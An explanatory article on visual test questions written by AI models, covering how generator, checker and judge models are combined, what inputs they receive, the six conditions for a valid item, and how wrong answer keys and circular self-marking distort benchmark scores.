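# Visual Test Questions Written by AI Models: How They Are Made, How They Fail and How Their Validity Is Checked

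## What a model-written visual test is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers find out what such a model can do largely by asking it questions about images, a task called visual question answering. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, expresses the task as $p(a \mid I, q)$, the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer $a$ when given an image $I$ and a question $q$, such as "How many people are on the boat?" A visual test is a set of such questions with the answers that count as correct. In a model-written test, an AI model wrote the questions and usually those answers as well.

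Each item in a test consists of an image, a question about it and an answer key, which is the answer the test counts as correct. Multiple-choice items also include wrong options. Most items belong to a theme, the topic or ability the question should test, such as counting or spatial relations.

A developer who wants to test whether a model can spot fire hazards might ask another model to write questions on that theme about a photograph of a kitchen counter. On the counter are a kettle and a chopping board with three oranges on it. The photograph shows no pan, hob (stovetop) or people. "How many oranges are on the board?" is an off-theme question because it fits the image but does not test the intended theme. "Is the pan on the hob unattended?" is about a fire hazard, but it is an absent-element question, which means it presupposes something the image does not show. If its answer key is "yes",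 a model that replies "there is no hob" is marked wrong for the best available reply. "Is anything lying against the kettle?" would fit both the image and the theme, since the kettle is the only thing on the counter that gets hot.

### Who writes, checks, answers and marks

Producing a test score involves four roles. The generator writes the question and usually the answer key. Before the test is given, the checker, which may be a person, a model or a program, decides whether each item is valid. The tested model then answers the questions, and the judge compares its answers with the key.

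Judging answers is not trivial, even for multiple-choice questions. In *LMMs-Eval*, a software suite for running many visual tests in one standard way, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers were marking these questions by different rules. Some counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct option the highest probability, while others required the model to write out the correct option letter, so their scores were not comparable. Free-text answers are harder still to judge, and developers often use a model to do it. For *VRSBench*, a test built on satellite and aerial photographs, Li, Ding and Elhoseiny (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 return 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, with instructions to accept synonyms such as "pond" and "swimming pool". Ponds and swimming pools are different things in an aerial photograph, so this rule could mark a wrong answer as right.

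Some developers give each job to a different model. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote most of the questions and their answers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their difficulty and similarity, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B judged the replies. In other projects, one model does more than one job. Li and colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write the questions, had people check them, and then tested GPT-4V on them too. It scored 65.6%, while three smaller open models that the team had trained on another part of the same dataset scored 76.0% to 77.8%. GPT-4V also took the test with only the pictures, without the list of objects and their positions, drawn from existing labels, that it had when writing the questions.

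The judge can also be one of the tested models. Zhang and colleagues built LiveBench, a visual test that they update from current news pages, and used GPT-4o as the main judge. GPT-4o also ranked first in the September 2024 edition with 92.0, ahead of the smaller GPT-4o mini at 91.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 90.3. Differences this small would be weak evidence for a ranking even with an outside judge.

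*AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) goes further in letting models test one another. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet served as examiners, and the program picked one at random each time it needed a question. An image generator drew the pictures to order, and the examiners checked them with simple questions such as "Is there a wooden chair in the image?" Using several examiners was meant to prevent any model from being "the player and the referee at the same time". But all three were also among the nine tested models, so each could still be tested on some questions it had written itself.

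In the most extreme case, one model writes a question, approves it, answers it and marks its own answer. Training loops come closest to this. *VisPlay* (2025) combines a question generator, a reasoner and an evaluator in a single self-improving vision-language system with no outside supervision. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar but text-only automatic evaluation, which uses separate prompts to write further questions about a concept, produce correct and subtly wrong answers, and judge those answers.

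When the same model does every step, its mistakes can go undetected. Suppose it mistakes the kettle in the kitchen photograph for a saucepan. It writes a question about the saucepan, finds nothing wrong with the question, gives the answer in the key and marks that answer correct. The steps all agree, but the item is worthless because they share the same mistake. A separate checker that recognizes objects more accurately would have caught the mistake when it reviewed the question. A related worry is self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test it wrote, compared with its standing on an independent test.

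### Why developers let models write tests

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that any model reaches. Its saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 0.78 when the gap is half its standard error and 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error. Of 60 text-only benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. That count is uncertain because the formula treats a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, which inflates the standard error. When the team used the full $n$, more than four in five benchmarks moved into a different band of the scale, though their order stayed much the same.

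Visual tests also contain many items that nearly all models answer correctly. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models of very different strength on 23,250 items from 18 widely used visual benchmarks. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Such items take computing time but provide almost no information about which model is better.

If tests saturate because they age, the natural remedy is to replace them often, and models can write replacements quickly. Akhtar and colleagues partly support this argument. They found that saturation was most consistently associated with a test's age and a small number of items, while keeping the questions secret made no visible difference (only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence). Tests curated by experts also held up better than others of comparable age. Fully synthetic tests were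 mostly unsaturated, but they were also new. The case for model-written tests therefore rests on how fast developers can replace them, since nobody has shown that they stay unsaturated as they age.

Items from fixed tests can also end up in the web pages and public datasets that models are trained on. Zhang and colleagues compared more than 20 benchmarks with the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They found identical images, near-identical images, and questions with the same structure as the training questions. The overlap exceeded 20% for ChartQA, VQAv2, COCO2014 and GQA, which is unsurprising because LLaVA's developers had trained it on the portions of those datasets meant for training. To avoid such overlap, the team built LiveBench. Each month a chain of models turns screenshots of news sites and forums into about 500 questions, of which 100 to 300 survive scoring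 and a manual review. A model cannot have memorised a story that broke after its training ended. The team concedes that the questions may be worse than ones that people curate, but accepts this because the test can be renewed cheaply.

A third motive is to test abilities for which no test exists yet. For example, there is no standard set of kitchen photographs with questions about fire hazards. In the system of Bao and colleagues, a user names an ability, such as spatial understanding. An examiner model divides it into four broad aspects and each of those into six finer ones. The image generator then draws ten pictures for each finer aspect at each of three levels of difficulty, which makes 720 pictures, with questions.

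Li and colleagues had people check what GPT-4V had drafted, and reported the cost. For each image, annotators reviewed a caption, descriptions of up to five objects and, on average, about four questions with their answers. This took about 120 seconds per image, or 1,004 hours for 29,614 images, and cost around $0.21 per image, or $6,200 in total. The figures imply pay of roughly six dollars an hour, and a project that needed radiologists or fire inspectors would pay many times as much. The total covers only verification. Having a model write the test removes one large expense but leaves the cost of checking, which is why developers are tempted to hand that to a model too.

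### From training data to tests

The practice grew out of a way to make training data. In 2022 language models continued text well but followed instructions badly, and good examples of instructions with responses were expensive to collect. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's text model GPT-3 write such examples itself. They began with 175 handwritten tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it add new ones. GPT-3 then produced an input and an output for every new instruction. A filter discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones or that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and the team trained GPT-3 on them.

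One author checked the quality of a random sample of 200 instructions, each with one example. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct in only 58%. All three parts were sound in 54%. No second reader judged the sample, but the results leave little doubt that nearly half of the material had at least one fault.

Despite the errors, training on these examples raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers, across 119 kinds of task that it had not trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that wrong examples still taught the model something because they often had the right format or were partly right. The errors did do some harm, since training on outputs that a stronger model had rewritten gave results 10% better. For a further test on the kinds of request that users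 make, the team wrote 252 new tasks themselves instead of taking them from GPT-3's output.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) applied the method to images. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), no strong vision-language model was publicly available to act as a teacher at the time. The text-only GPT-4 therefore worked from captions and bounding boxes (coordinates that mark where each object lies) instead of the images themselves. It produced 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, which were used to train LLaVA. *Visual Instruction Tuning* also reports that LLaVA achieved 85.1% of GPT-4's score on a synthetic set of instructions, so machine-written material was already being used for testing as well as training.

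Errors do less harm in training than in a test. Even recent models can improve when many of the answer keys they train on are wrong. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, studied models that train on questions they write themselves about unlabelled images. No human supplies the answer key, so earlier methods use either the majority among the model's own sampled answers or the verdict of a model judge. In September 2026, in work with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, human raters checked 500 generated questions and found that 24% of the majority-vote keys and 18% of the judge's keys were wrong. Yet three earlier methods that depend on agreement within the model's own output raised its average score over ten benchmarks in eight of nine comparisons, though only by 0.19 to 0.45 points.

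Those ten benchmarks were independent of the faulty questions. A separate test like this can show a developer whether training on bad data helped, but if the test itself contains bad data, the developer has no such check unless somebody inspects the items. Each wrong key takes a point from a model that answered correctly and may give one to a model that makes the same mistake as the generator. If the 200 examples from GPT-3 had been test items, a flawless model would have disagreed with the key on about 42% of them. Adding more items does not help if the generator keeps making the same kind of mistake.

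Much smaller error rates also do harm. Yuan and colleagues cite an audit by Northcutt and colleagues that found an average of 3.3% wrong labels across ten major benchmarks, enough to change the ranking of models. In Yuan and colleagues' own pool of 23,250 visual items, all 12 models got 695 wrong. These were the hardest questions in the collection judging by scores alone, but people who examined them found that 27.8%, about 190 items, were defective.

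## How a model is made to write questions about images

The mistakes a generator makes depend largely on its input. It can misread a photograph, and if it is given only a caption, it has to guess at everything the caption leaves out. Developers use five main kinds of input, and the table gives one faulty item that could result from each for the kitchen photograph with the kettle and the three oranges.

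| What the generator receives | A faulty item it could write | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The image, with a request for a question | "How many oranges are on the board?" Key: four | The generator miscounted |
| A caption: "a kettle and some fruit in a kitchen" | "What is next to the bananas?" | The generator guessed which fruit the caption meant |
| A list of labelled objects: kettle, board, three oranges | "Is there a cable in the picture?" Key: no | Nobody had labelled the kettle's cable |
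| The image, with no request at all | "A kettle beside a chopping board." | The generator wrote a caption, not a question |
| The image and the theme "fire hazards" | "Is the tea towel too close to the flame?" | The scene had little to do with the theme, so the generator made something up |

Many projects combine these inputs. The generator for VRSBench, for instance, saw both the aerial photograph and a list of labelled objects.

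### What each input does to the questions

The simplest method is to show the generator an image and ask for a question. The generator can use any visible detail, including ones that no caption would mention, but if it misreads the image, the error ends up in the question or the answer key. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026), a project in which a model writes and filters questions about unlabelled images, warns that a well-formed question can also be shallow, ambiguous, only loosely connected to the image, or nearly identical to another question about it. Near-duplicates give one small skill too much weight in a test. A checker who reads items one at a time will miss them, so the project also measures how much the questions about each image differ in meaning.

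A generator that reads only text about the image cannot misread the picture. GPT-4 worked this way when it wrote LLaVA's training material from captions and bounding boxes. However, a caption mentions only what its writer found worth mentioning, so the questions cluster around the obvious parts of the scene. When the generator asks about anything else, it has to rely on what such scenes usually contain, which can easily produce absent-element questions.

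Text matches a picture much more closely when the picture is made from the text. In *Multimodal Self-Instruct*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo think up a chart, clock face, road map or other abstract image, invent the data for it and write the code that draws it. The model then wrote questions from the idea, the data and the code. If the code sets a clock to 8:10, the model can write the correct answer to "What time is shown on the dial?" without seeing the image. The team chose code because most text-to-image models cannot control fine details, so their pictures may not match the text.

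Even exact data did not guarantee correct answers. Graduate students rated samples of the items on a five-point scale, and the average score for answer accuracy rose from 3.5 to 4.3 after the team discarded poor images and took a vote among several of the model's answers. The score for image aesthetics, which covered whether details were visible and whether objects overlapped, rose from 2.4 to 4.0. Visibility matters because a generator that reads only the code can easily write a question about a label hidden behind another label.

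Object labels are more reliable than captions because people or detection programs have matched each one to something in the picture. A scene graph adds the relations between objects, such as "cup, left of, plate". Heakl and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-VL-2B parse each image into structured information, which was then used to fill templates such as "Are there any [objects] [relation] the [anchor]?" A program, not the model, worked out the correct answer to each question. Longer templates combine two relations.

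With this method, an omission affects some questions more than others. If the parse missed a window, "Are there any windows in the image?" gets the key "no", and missed objects also make counts too low. A question about where the cup is relative to the plate only needs those two objects and their relation to be recorded correctly. Labels also limit what a test can cover, since the generator cannot ask about anything that nobody labelled. *InsightVQA* (2026), a test about emotions in images, imposes this kind of limit on purpose. Its questions must be based on a list of verified visual details, and a model rejects any item whose answer mentions something outside the list or absent from the image. A model then rewrites the rejected items using a separate prompt.

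At the other extreme, the generator receives an image and no instructions. A chat model's input normally consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the image, the user's request and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. To get more varied requests, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Oasis*, cut the input off after the image. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B then continued the text by writing a request that a user might have made. These requests were in 46 languages and were more varied than those from fixed prompts.

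Some of the outputs were captions, which the team removed with a classifier. Models then scored the remaining instructions from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the image contains the information needed to answer, the wording is clear, the question matches what the image shows, and the question makes sense as language. In a trial on 311,000 images containing text, 70,000 instructions remained after filtering.

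Zhang, Cui and colleagues, who wanted training data, tried two ways of removing bad answers. Models trained on the filtered data averaged slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (55.4 and 54.5, compared with 56.1 without filtering), so they left the answers unfiltered. A test made from such data would have an unchecked answer key.

A model given no request is also given no theme. Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Mining From Images*, used the same method with a smaller Qwen model and found that it drifted towards captions and descriptions unless they added a short prompt naming a type of task. These prompts can also introduce errors. One in the "spatial" group calls for an instruction to explain whether the scene is indoors or outdoors, which has little to do with where objects are, so the model could follow it perfectly and still write an off-theme question. A prompt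 in the mathematics group is about the concept "represented in the diagram", which can lead to an absent-element question if the image has no diagram. The team then ranked the results with a reward model, which scores the quality of text. Because the reward model takes only text as input, it cannot detect whether the image contains what the question mentions.

Most tests need a theme, so it is natural to give the generator both an image and a theme. However, the generator must then write a question even when the image does not suit the theme. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) generated questions for every combination of task and complexity level on a fixed list. Each of the 394 images therefore got exactly 18 questions, regardless of what it showed, for a total of 7,092. Automated checks and human review removed 28% of them, leaving 5,095. Some may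 have been removed for other reasons, but a fixed quota makes mismatches between image and theme likely.

In *Synthetic Multimodal Question Generation*, Wu, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to refuse if it could not write a coherent question in a required style, such as a comparison or a calculation. They gave the model related passages, tables and images from Wikipedia, with a caption and a longer text description for each image, and let it choose which sources to use. A further call to GPT-4 Turbo checked that the question fitted the style, that the answer was correct and that every chosen source was necessary. The option to refuse is easy to add, but it helps only if the generator recognizes that the material is unsuitable. If it has mistaken a kettle for a pan on a hob, for example, it has no reason to refuse.

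### AutoBench-V, step by step

AutoBench-V, the system in which examiner models test one another, avoids a mismatch in another way, by choosing the theme first and then making a picture to suit it. Bao and colleagues had an examiner split the requested ability into broad aspects and then into finer ones, because a single list tended to repeat itself. With the settings they chose, adding the finer aspects raised their measure of diversity from 0.786 to 0.849.

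The examiner then writes picture descriptions at three levels of difficulty. An easy description has one subject and a plain background, such as a polished red apple with a leaf on a reflective surface. A medium one has several objects that interact, such as a golden retriever chasing an orange ball along a beach. A hard one has three or four main elements, or complications such as reflections and unusual light. An example is a black cat on a windowsill behind rain-streaked glass, with the room reflected in the window and a city skyline at sunset outside.

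Examiners also tend to describe the same scenes repeatedly. For spatial understanding, they might keep describing city streets. The program therefore records a topic word and a few keywords for each description and links them in a network. In each round, it bars one more of the most connected words from later descriptions.

The image generator Flux-1.1-Pro draws each description. To find out whether the picture matches, an examiner writes six simple questions from the description, mostly of the yes/no kind, and a model answers them from the picture. The alignment score is

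$$S = \frac{\text{number of questions answered correctly}}{\text{number of questions asked}}$$

where the correct answers are those that follow from the description. If $S$ falls below a threshold, Flux draws the picture again. The threshold is 1 for easy pictures. It is 0.8 for medium and hard ones, because a stricter rule would reject too many. With six questions, one wrong answer gives 0.83 and the picture passes, while two give 0.67 and it fails. A medium or hard picture can therefore go into the test with one known defect, which the program records.

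This check has large gaps. The picture of the cat has at least seven things to verify: the cat, its colour, the windowsill, the raindrops, the reflected room, the skyline and the sunset. The questions also do not cover objects that Flux added without being told to. The vision-language model that does the checking can also misread a picture, and so pass a bad one or reject a good one.

Next, a randomly chosen examiner writes the test question. It receives the aspect, the difficulty level, the description and the list of defects, but not the picture. Bao and colleagues instruct it to avoid the defective elements and anything the description leaves vague. For example, if a description mentions a forest of glowing plants without giving their number, the examiner should not ask how many there are. The question must have four options, with only one right answer.

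The advantage of writing questions from a description is that the examiner takes the answer key from text it can read without error. But examiners sometimes add details that the text doesn't contain. One published question asks how many times longer the whale is than the boat in a picture described as "a colossal blue whale" breaching near "a small sailboat". The key is "10 times longer", but the description gives no lengths, so the examiner must have made the figure up. Claude-3-Haiku answered four to five times, based on the usual sizes of whales and sailboats. Bao and colleagues present this as an error of reasoning, although the correct answer depends on the picture, which the examiner never saw.

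#### Making the wrong options harder

The examiners' wrong options were at first too easy to rule out. Without seeing the pictures, the tested models answered about 40% to 60% of the questions on basic understanding correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance. GPT-4o did better on hard questions (60%) than on easy ones (under 40%), perhaps because questions about complicated scenes contain more clues to the answer.

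To fix this, a randomly chosen examiner receives the question and the correct option, which is labelled as wrong. Without seeing the picture, the examiner has to propose a different answer, which replaces one or more of the original wrong options. The new option is what a model would guess without the picture, so it attracts any tested model that is guessing. Scores without the pictures fell considerably. In the whale item, the option that Claude-3-Haiku chose probably came from this step, because it includes an aside about the average lengths of a blue whale and a sailboat.

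The examiner has to make the new option different from the key, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the option is false. The original wrong options may also be true of the picture. In another published item, the question is what is behind a woman on a crosswalk. The key is a yellow taxi, and one of the wrong options is a traffic light pole. The description does not mention a pole, but an image generator could easily draw one at a crosswalk. If Flux put one behind her, the item has two right answers, and six questions about the description would not reveal the error.

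#### How often the items were sound

Five students judged by majority vote whether the questions and keys were clear, correct and consistent with the pictures. They accepted 95.20% of the easy items, 88.13% of the medium ones and 84.55% of the hard ones. These figures apply to the examiners and image generator of 2024. They don't show which step caused the failures, but this pattern would be expected from the procedure, because harder pictures contain more details that Flux can get wrong and their threshold is lower.

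The rates also don't reflect whether a question tested the requested ability. The students' guidelines for judging questions and answers covered clarity, accuracy and consistency with the image, while relevance to the aspect appeared only in the guidelines for judging the descriptions. An off-topic question with a correct answer could therefore count as sound. Even without counting such questions, more than one in seven hard items was faulty, and the four best models scored within two points of one another at that level.

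### Writing from the picture alone

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* compares four ways of having Gemini-2.5-Pro write questions about the same 540 images. In one, the model received only the image. In the other three, it also received text to build on: the question people had already written for the image, a set of simpler sub-questions about it, or both.

The image-only prompt instructs Gemini to write a single "extremely challenging" question that nobody could answer without inspecting the image. The question must not describe or hint at what the image shows. It should have one objective answer and require several steps of reasoning, for instance about spatial relations, trends or calculations from visible features. Gemini also has to write out its reasoning and then give an answer, which becomes the key. The other three prompts use the same template but replace the rule about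 visual-only answers. One instructs Gemini to make the existing question harder and more dependent on the image, and the other two instruct it to merge the sub-questions into one.

Human reviewers then checked every key. They corrected 231 of the 540 keys (42.8%) that Gemini had written from the image alone. For the versions with text, they corrected 21.9% when Gemini had the existing question, 11.7% when it had sub-questions and 11.9% when it had both.

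*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* interprets the high figure as a sign of difficulty rather than noise in the generation process, but it can be both. A key that reviewers had to replace was wrong, however hard the question. The prompt made such errors likely because it asked a strong model for questions that strong models would struggle with, and the generator is likely to get the keys to those questions wrong too.

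The image-only questions were also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 3.64 to 3.77 for the others. Still, existing questions and sub-questions probably helped by directing Gemini to things that were in the picture.

Gemini-2.5-Pro also took the test and matched the corrected answer keys on only 35.9% of the image-only questions, although reviewers had left 57.2% of its own keys unchanged. This is probably because noticing a detail and writing a question about it is easier than finding the same detail when someone else asks.

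AutoBench-V had to repair questions that could be answered without the image, but the image-only questions avoided this problem. Six open models that received them without the images answered only 2.2% to 3.9% correctly. The rule against describing the image may have helped, but the open answer format probably mattered more, because the same models scored only 5.2% to 8.7% without the images on the original questions, which people had written under no such rule.

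The two sets of figures come from different generators, criteria, answer formats and images, so they do not show that writing from descriptions is about three times as reliable as writing from images. The 540 images included charts, documents and mathematical figures, whereas AutoBench-V used scenes that Flux could draw. AutoBench-V's approach makes the content of a picture easier to control, but its main drawback is that drawings cannot replace real photographs or scanned forms when a developer needs to test a model on them.

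### Image models that draw the whole question

In these methods, the question is text that accompanies a picture. In *JMMMU-Pro*, Baek, Aizawa and colleagues (2025) used an image model to put both into one image. They started from JMMMU, a Japanese test with 1,320 questions on subjects ranging from medicine to Japanese art. They gave Google's Nano Banana Pro each question with its original picture and answer options, and it drew them together as a single scene, such as a photographed exam sheet, a whiteboard, a web page or a television quiz show. The model being tested therefore has to read the question from the image.

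The team prompted the image model, Nano Banana Pro, to keep every character and picture unchanged and not to work out the answer. The model therefore did not create the question or the answer key, and its errors were mostly copying errors. In the first round of review, 71% of the images passed. The rest failed mainly because the model replaced the original picture with an unrelated one, made text unreadable, dropped or altered part of the question, or produced an unnatural-looking scene. The team regenerated these images, sometimes with a modified prompt, until the results were acceptable.

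This did not work for 67 items, about 5% of the test, so the team made those images by hand. Of these, 36 had small or intricate text in the original picture, and 16 had very long questions. Eight involved material such as chemical formulas or musical notation, two had extreme proportions, and the image model's policy restrictions blocked five.

These questions are easier to review than newly written ones because reviewers can compare each image with the original item. They do not need to know the answer, so someone with no medical training can check a medical question. But any mistake in the original is carried into the new test. The team found and corrected two such errors in JMMMU.

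Few copying errors seem to have remained in the drawn version. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 89.8% on the original to 87.0% on the drawn version, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.5% to 83.3%. Both models would usually have answered incorrectly if a question had been garbled or missing. The much larger drops among open models, such as LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's fall from 51.7% to 32.0%, are therefore more likely to come from those models' trouble reading and interpreting the images.

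## What makes a question valid

An item works as intended when a model earns the point by looking at the picture and using the ability under test, and cannot easily earn it any other way. To do this, an item must meet six conditions. The examples below use the kitchen photograph with the kettle and the three oranges, and their theme is fire hazards. In the photograph, nothing is lying against the kettle, and its cable runs out of the frame. The question "Is anything lying against the kettle?" with the key "no" meets all six conditions. Each item in the list fails exactly one.

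1. The question serves the theme. "How many oranges are on the board?" (key: three) fails because it tests counting.
2. Everything that the question presupposes is in the image. "Is anything lying against the kettle next to the toaster?" (key: no) fails because there is no toaster. The answer is still clear, since the picture shows only one kettle.
3. The image supplies enough to answer. "Is the kettle plugged in?" (key: yes) fails because the socket is outside the frame. The key happens to be true, but only the photographer knows that.
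4. Exactly one answer is right. "What in this picture could catch fire?" (key: the chopping board) fails because the plastic around the cable could catch fire too.
5. The answer key is correct. "Is anything lying against the kettle?" fails if the key is "yes".
6. The question is image-dependent, which means that nobody can answer it reliably without seeing the image. "Would it be safe to drape a tea towel over this kettle while it boils?" (key: no) fails because common sense is enough.

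In practice, one fault often breaks several conditions at once. For example, "Is the pan on the hob unattended?" has no right answer if the image shows no pan or hob, so a key of "yes" or "no" is also wrong. A checker who records only "wrong key" misses the false presupposition that caused the error, and a developer who then changes "yes" to "no" does not fix the question.

### Validity, difficulty and naturalness

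Difficulty doesn't determine whether a question is valid, since a trivially easy question can be valid and one that every model gets wrong may be defective. Yuan and colleagues found many defective items among the hard ones in 18 established benchmarks. They first removed items that models could answer without the image and items that nearly all models got right, which left 8,831. They then used simple rules to flag suspicious items, such as those where most models gave the same answer but it differed from the answer key. Five models reviewed the flagged items, and human experts reviewed those the models rejected. The experts confirmed that 1,569 items were defective, nearly 18% of the 8,831.

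Selecting for difficulty increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because these questions look hard when correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong keys and models answer 80% of the other 95 correctly. Discarding every question the models are marked as getting right leaves 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

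*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made difficulty one of its criteria. It consists of short factual questions about images, and GPT-4o generated or rewrote many of the questions. The researchers dropped or revised any question that four models all answered correctly. Two annotators also checked each answer against outside sources, which should have caught many of the wrong answer keys that this filter lets through.

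Clumsy wording is also separate from validity. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test built from primary-school problems, rates flaws by severity and classes one as minor if it is unlikely to stop a student from understanding and answering the question. Examples are a small grammatical slip or a stray mouse cursor over the picture. A question with such a flaw still works, whereas the question about the unattended pan is invalid even though it is written in good English.

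A test made entirely of valid items may still not measure the ability in its title, because the six conditions apply to each item separately and cannot reveal gaps in coverage. A model might correctly answer a hundred valid questions about whether something is touching a kettle and still overlook a candle under a curtain.

### What published rubrics leave out

Developers rarely check all six conditions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about charts, clocks and maps drawn by code, then asked students to score the results on image aesthetics, answer accuracy, "question rationality" and "image-instruction relevance". Question rationality covers whether the question is reasonable, clearly worded and moderately difficult. It has only three levels, so a clear but trivial question and a suitably hard but ambiguous one could both get the middle score. Image-instruction relevance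 covers whether the answer relates to the image and whether someone could answer without looking at it.

Cheng and colleagues set their strictest rules for the answer, which must be undisputed, stable over time and free of subjective interpretation. A question should therefore begin with "Which city?" rather than the vaguer "Which location?" The image must give enough context to answer the question, and it must not contain text that reveals the answer. The rule against revealing text does not exclude questions that a model can answer without the image.

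The most thorough of the three checklists belongs to HumbleBench, a test of whether models reject options that the image does not support. For this test Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 41,843 candidate questions from object labels, captions and machine-written descriptions. Every question had five options, the last of which was "None of the above". Four team members compared every candidate with its image, using a list of eight points:

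- The wording is clear and refers to things that people can identify in the image.
- The image alone is enough to answer, without captions or outside knowledge.
- Exactly one option is right.
- If the key is "None of the above", the image supports none of the other options.
- The wrong options are plausible but clearly wrong.
- Any attribute, such as a colour, is visible in the image.
- Any relation is plausible and runs in the right direction.
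- Any object in the question is visible, and people can verify any count.

Two of the six conditions are missing from this list, although both appear in the instructions to GPT-4-Turbo. The model had to limit each question to one type of error (object, attribute or relation) and write only questions that are unanswerable without the image. If it ignored either instruction, the team would not have noticed by following the checklist. "Answerable from the image alone" is a different requirement from "unanswerable without the image", and a question can meet one and fail the other. For example, "What colour is the green tiger?" can be answered from a picture of the tiger, but it can also be answered without the picture because the question states the colour.

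| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the theme | Missing | Missing | Only in the generator's instructions |
| Presupposes only what is in the image | Missing | Missing | Included |
| Image supplies enough | Missing | Included | Included |
| One right answer | Partly, under clear wording | Included | Included |
| Correct key | Included | Included | Included |
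| Image-dependent | Included, under relevance | Missing | Only in the generator's instructions |

All three groups checked the key, but none had checkers judge whether a question served its theme. This gap is easy to overlook because "relevant" can mean relevant to the image or to the theme. The question about the number of oranges is relevant only to the image, while the one about draping a tea towel over the kettle is relevant to the theme but hardly needs the image. Zhang and colleagues' students rated relevance at an average of 4.5 out of 5 before filtering and 4.4 after, but these ratings did not measure relevance to the theme. Bao and colleagues did mean relevance to the theme, but only for picture descriptions. The causes and frequency of off-theme and absent-element questions need separate treatment, so the rest of this section covers the other four conditions.

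### When the image does not settle the answer

Questions written by a model can claim more than the picture shows, as two written by GPT-4V did. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ActiView*, a test in which models see part of an image and have to zoom in or shift their view. They wrote the test's 325 questions themselves, but also tried having GPT-4V write questions. GPT-4V could decline unsuitable images, and it rated its own drafts.

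One question showed a table with large, elegant glasses and asked what the setting was. The options were a relaxed family dinner, a fast-food lunch, a formal meeting and a picnic, and the formal meeting was marked correct. Wang and colleagues object that the glasses would suit a dinner as well as a meeting, so the picture doesn't prove the answer. They also point out that the other options are easy to eliminate without looking further. A model therefore hardly needs the picture to choose the expected answer.

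The team then limited GPT-4V to counting, the type of question it wrote best. The model produced "How many umbrellas can be seen in the image?" for a scene in which some small objects might or might not be umbrellas. The image doesn't show clearly what these objects are, so the question also has more than one defensible answer. Wang and colleagues chose these two items as typical failures but do not report how often such failures occur.

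*MRAG-Suite* (2025), a test of models that look up documents and images before they answer, treats both faults as ambiguity. It calls a question ambiguous if "a reasonable reader cannot determine a single correct answer" without further constraints, such as a time, a unit or a particular object. It also counts a question about an image as ambiguous if the key evidence is blurred or out of sight. The reasonable-reader standard is sensible, because almost any question has a second reading if someone looks hard enough. But the two faults need different repairs, because rewording can fix a question with two readings but not one whose key evidence can't be seen in the image.

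Similar faults still turned up in November 2026. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built ContraSense, a test with pictures that defy common sense, such as a cat towering over city buildings. A language model wrote a caption and six multiple-choice questions for each picture, and an image generator made the picture from the caption. Five experts reviewed the results and found questions that gave away their own answers, had several right options or did not make clear which object they meant. Some pictures also did not match their captions.

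Lin and colleagues started with 18,000 image-caption pairs and ended with 4,698 question-answer items. With six questions for each picture, 18,000 pictures would come with 108,000 questions, of which 4,698 is about 4%. Dividing 4,698 by 18,000 gives 26%, but this is not a retention rate because it compares questions with pictures. Neither percentage is a rate of invalid questions, because the team also excluded pictures in which the thing asked about was small or not a main subject, and many of those items may have been sound.

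HumbleBench's checkers deleted similar questions, including one about the colour of a laptop that was both silver and white, and others about the texture of objects too small or distant to make out. Some doubtful ones remained. Five people later answered the same 25 finished questions, and the majority agreed with the answer key on 21 of them. On one question the majority chose a different option, and on three no option had a majority. Twenty-five questions are too few for a precise rate, but the three without a majority suggest that having exactly one right answer is partly a matter of degree.

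### Wrong keys and unfair marking

A clear question can still have the wrong answer key. In HumbleBench, checkers corrected the keys of 22.29% of the counting questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote. Among the attribute questions whose keys they corrected, 55.7% originally had "None of the above" as the key although another option was right. GPT-4-Turbo was given text descriptions of the objects but not the pictures. Tong and colleagues suspect that the descriptions had missed or misstated the attribute. If so, GPT-4-Turbo would have chosen "None of the above" because no other option matched the description.

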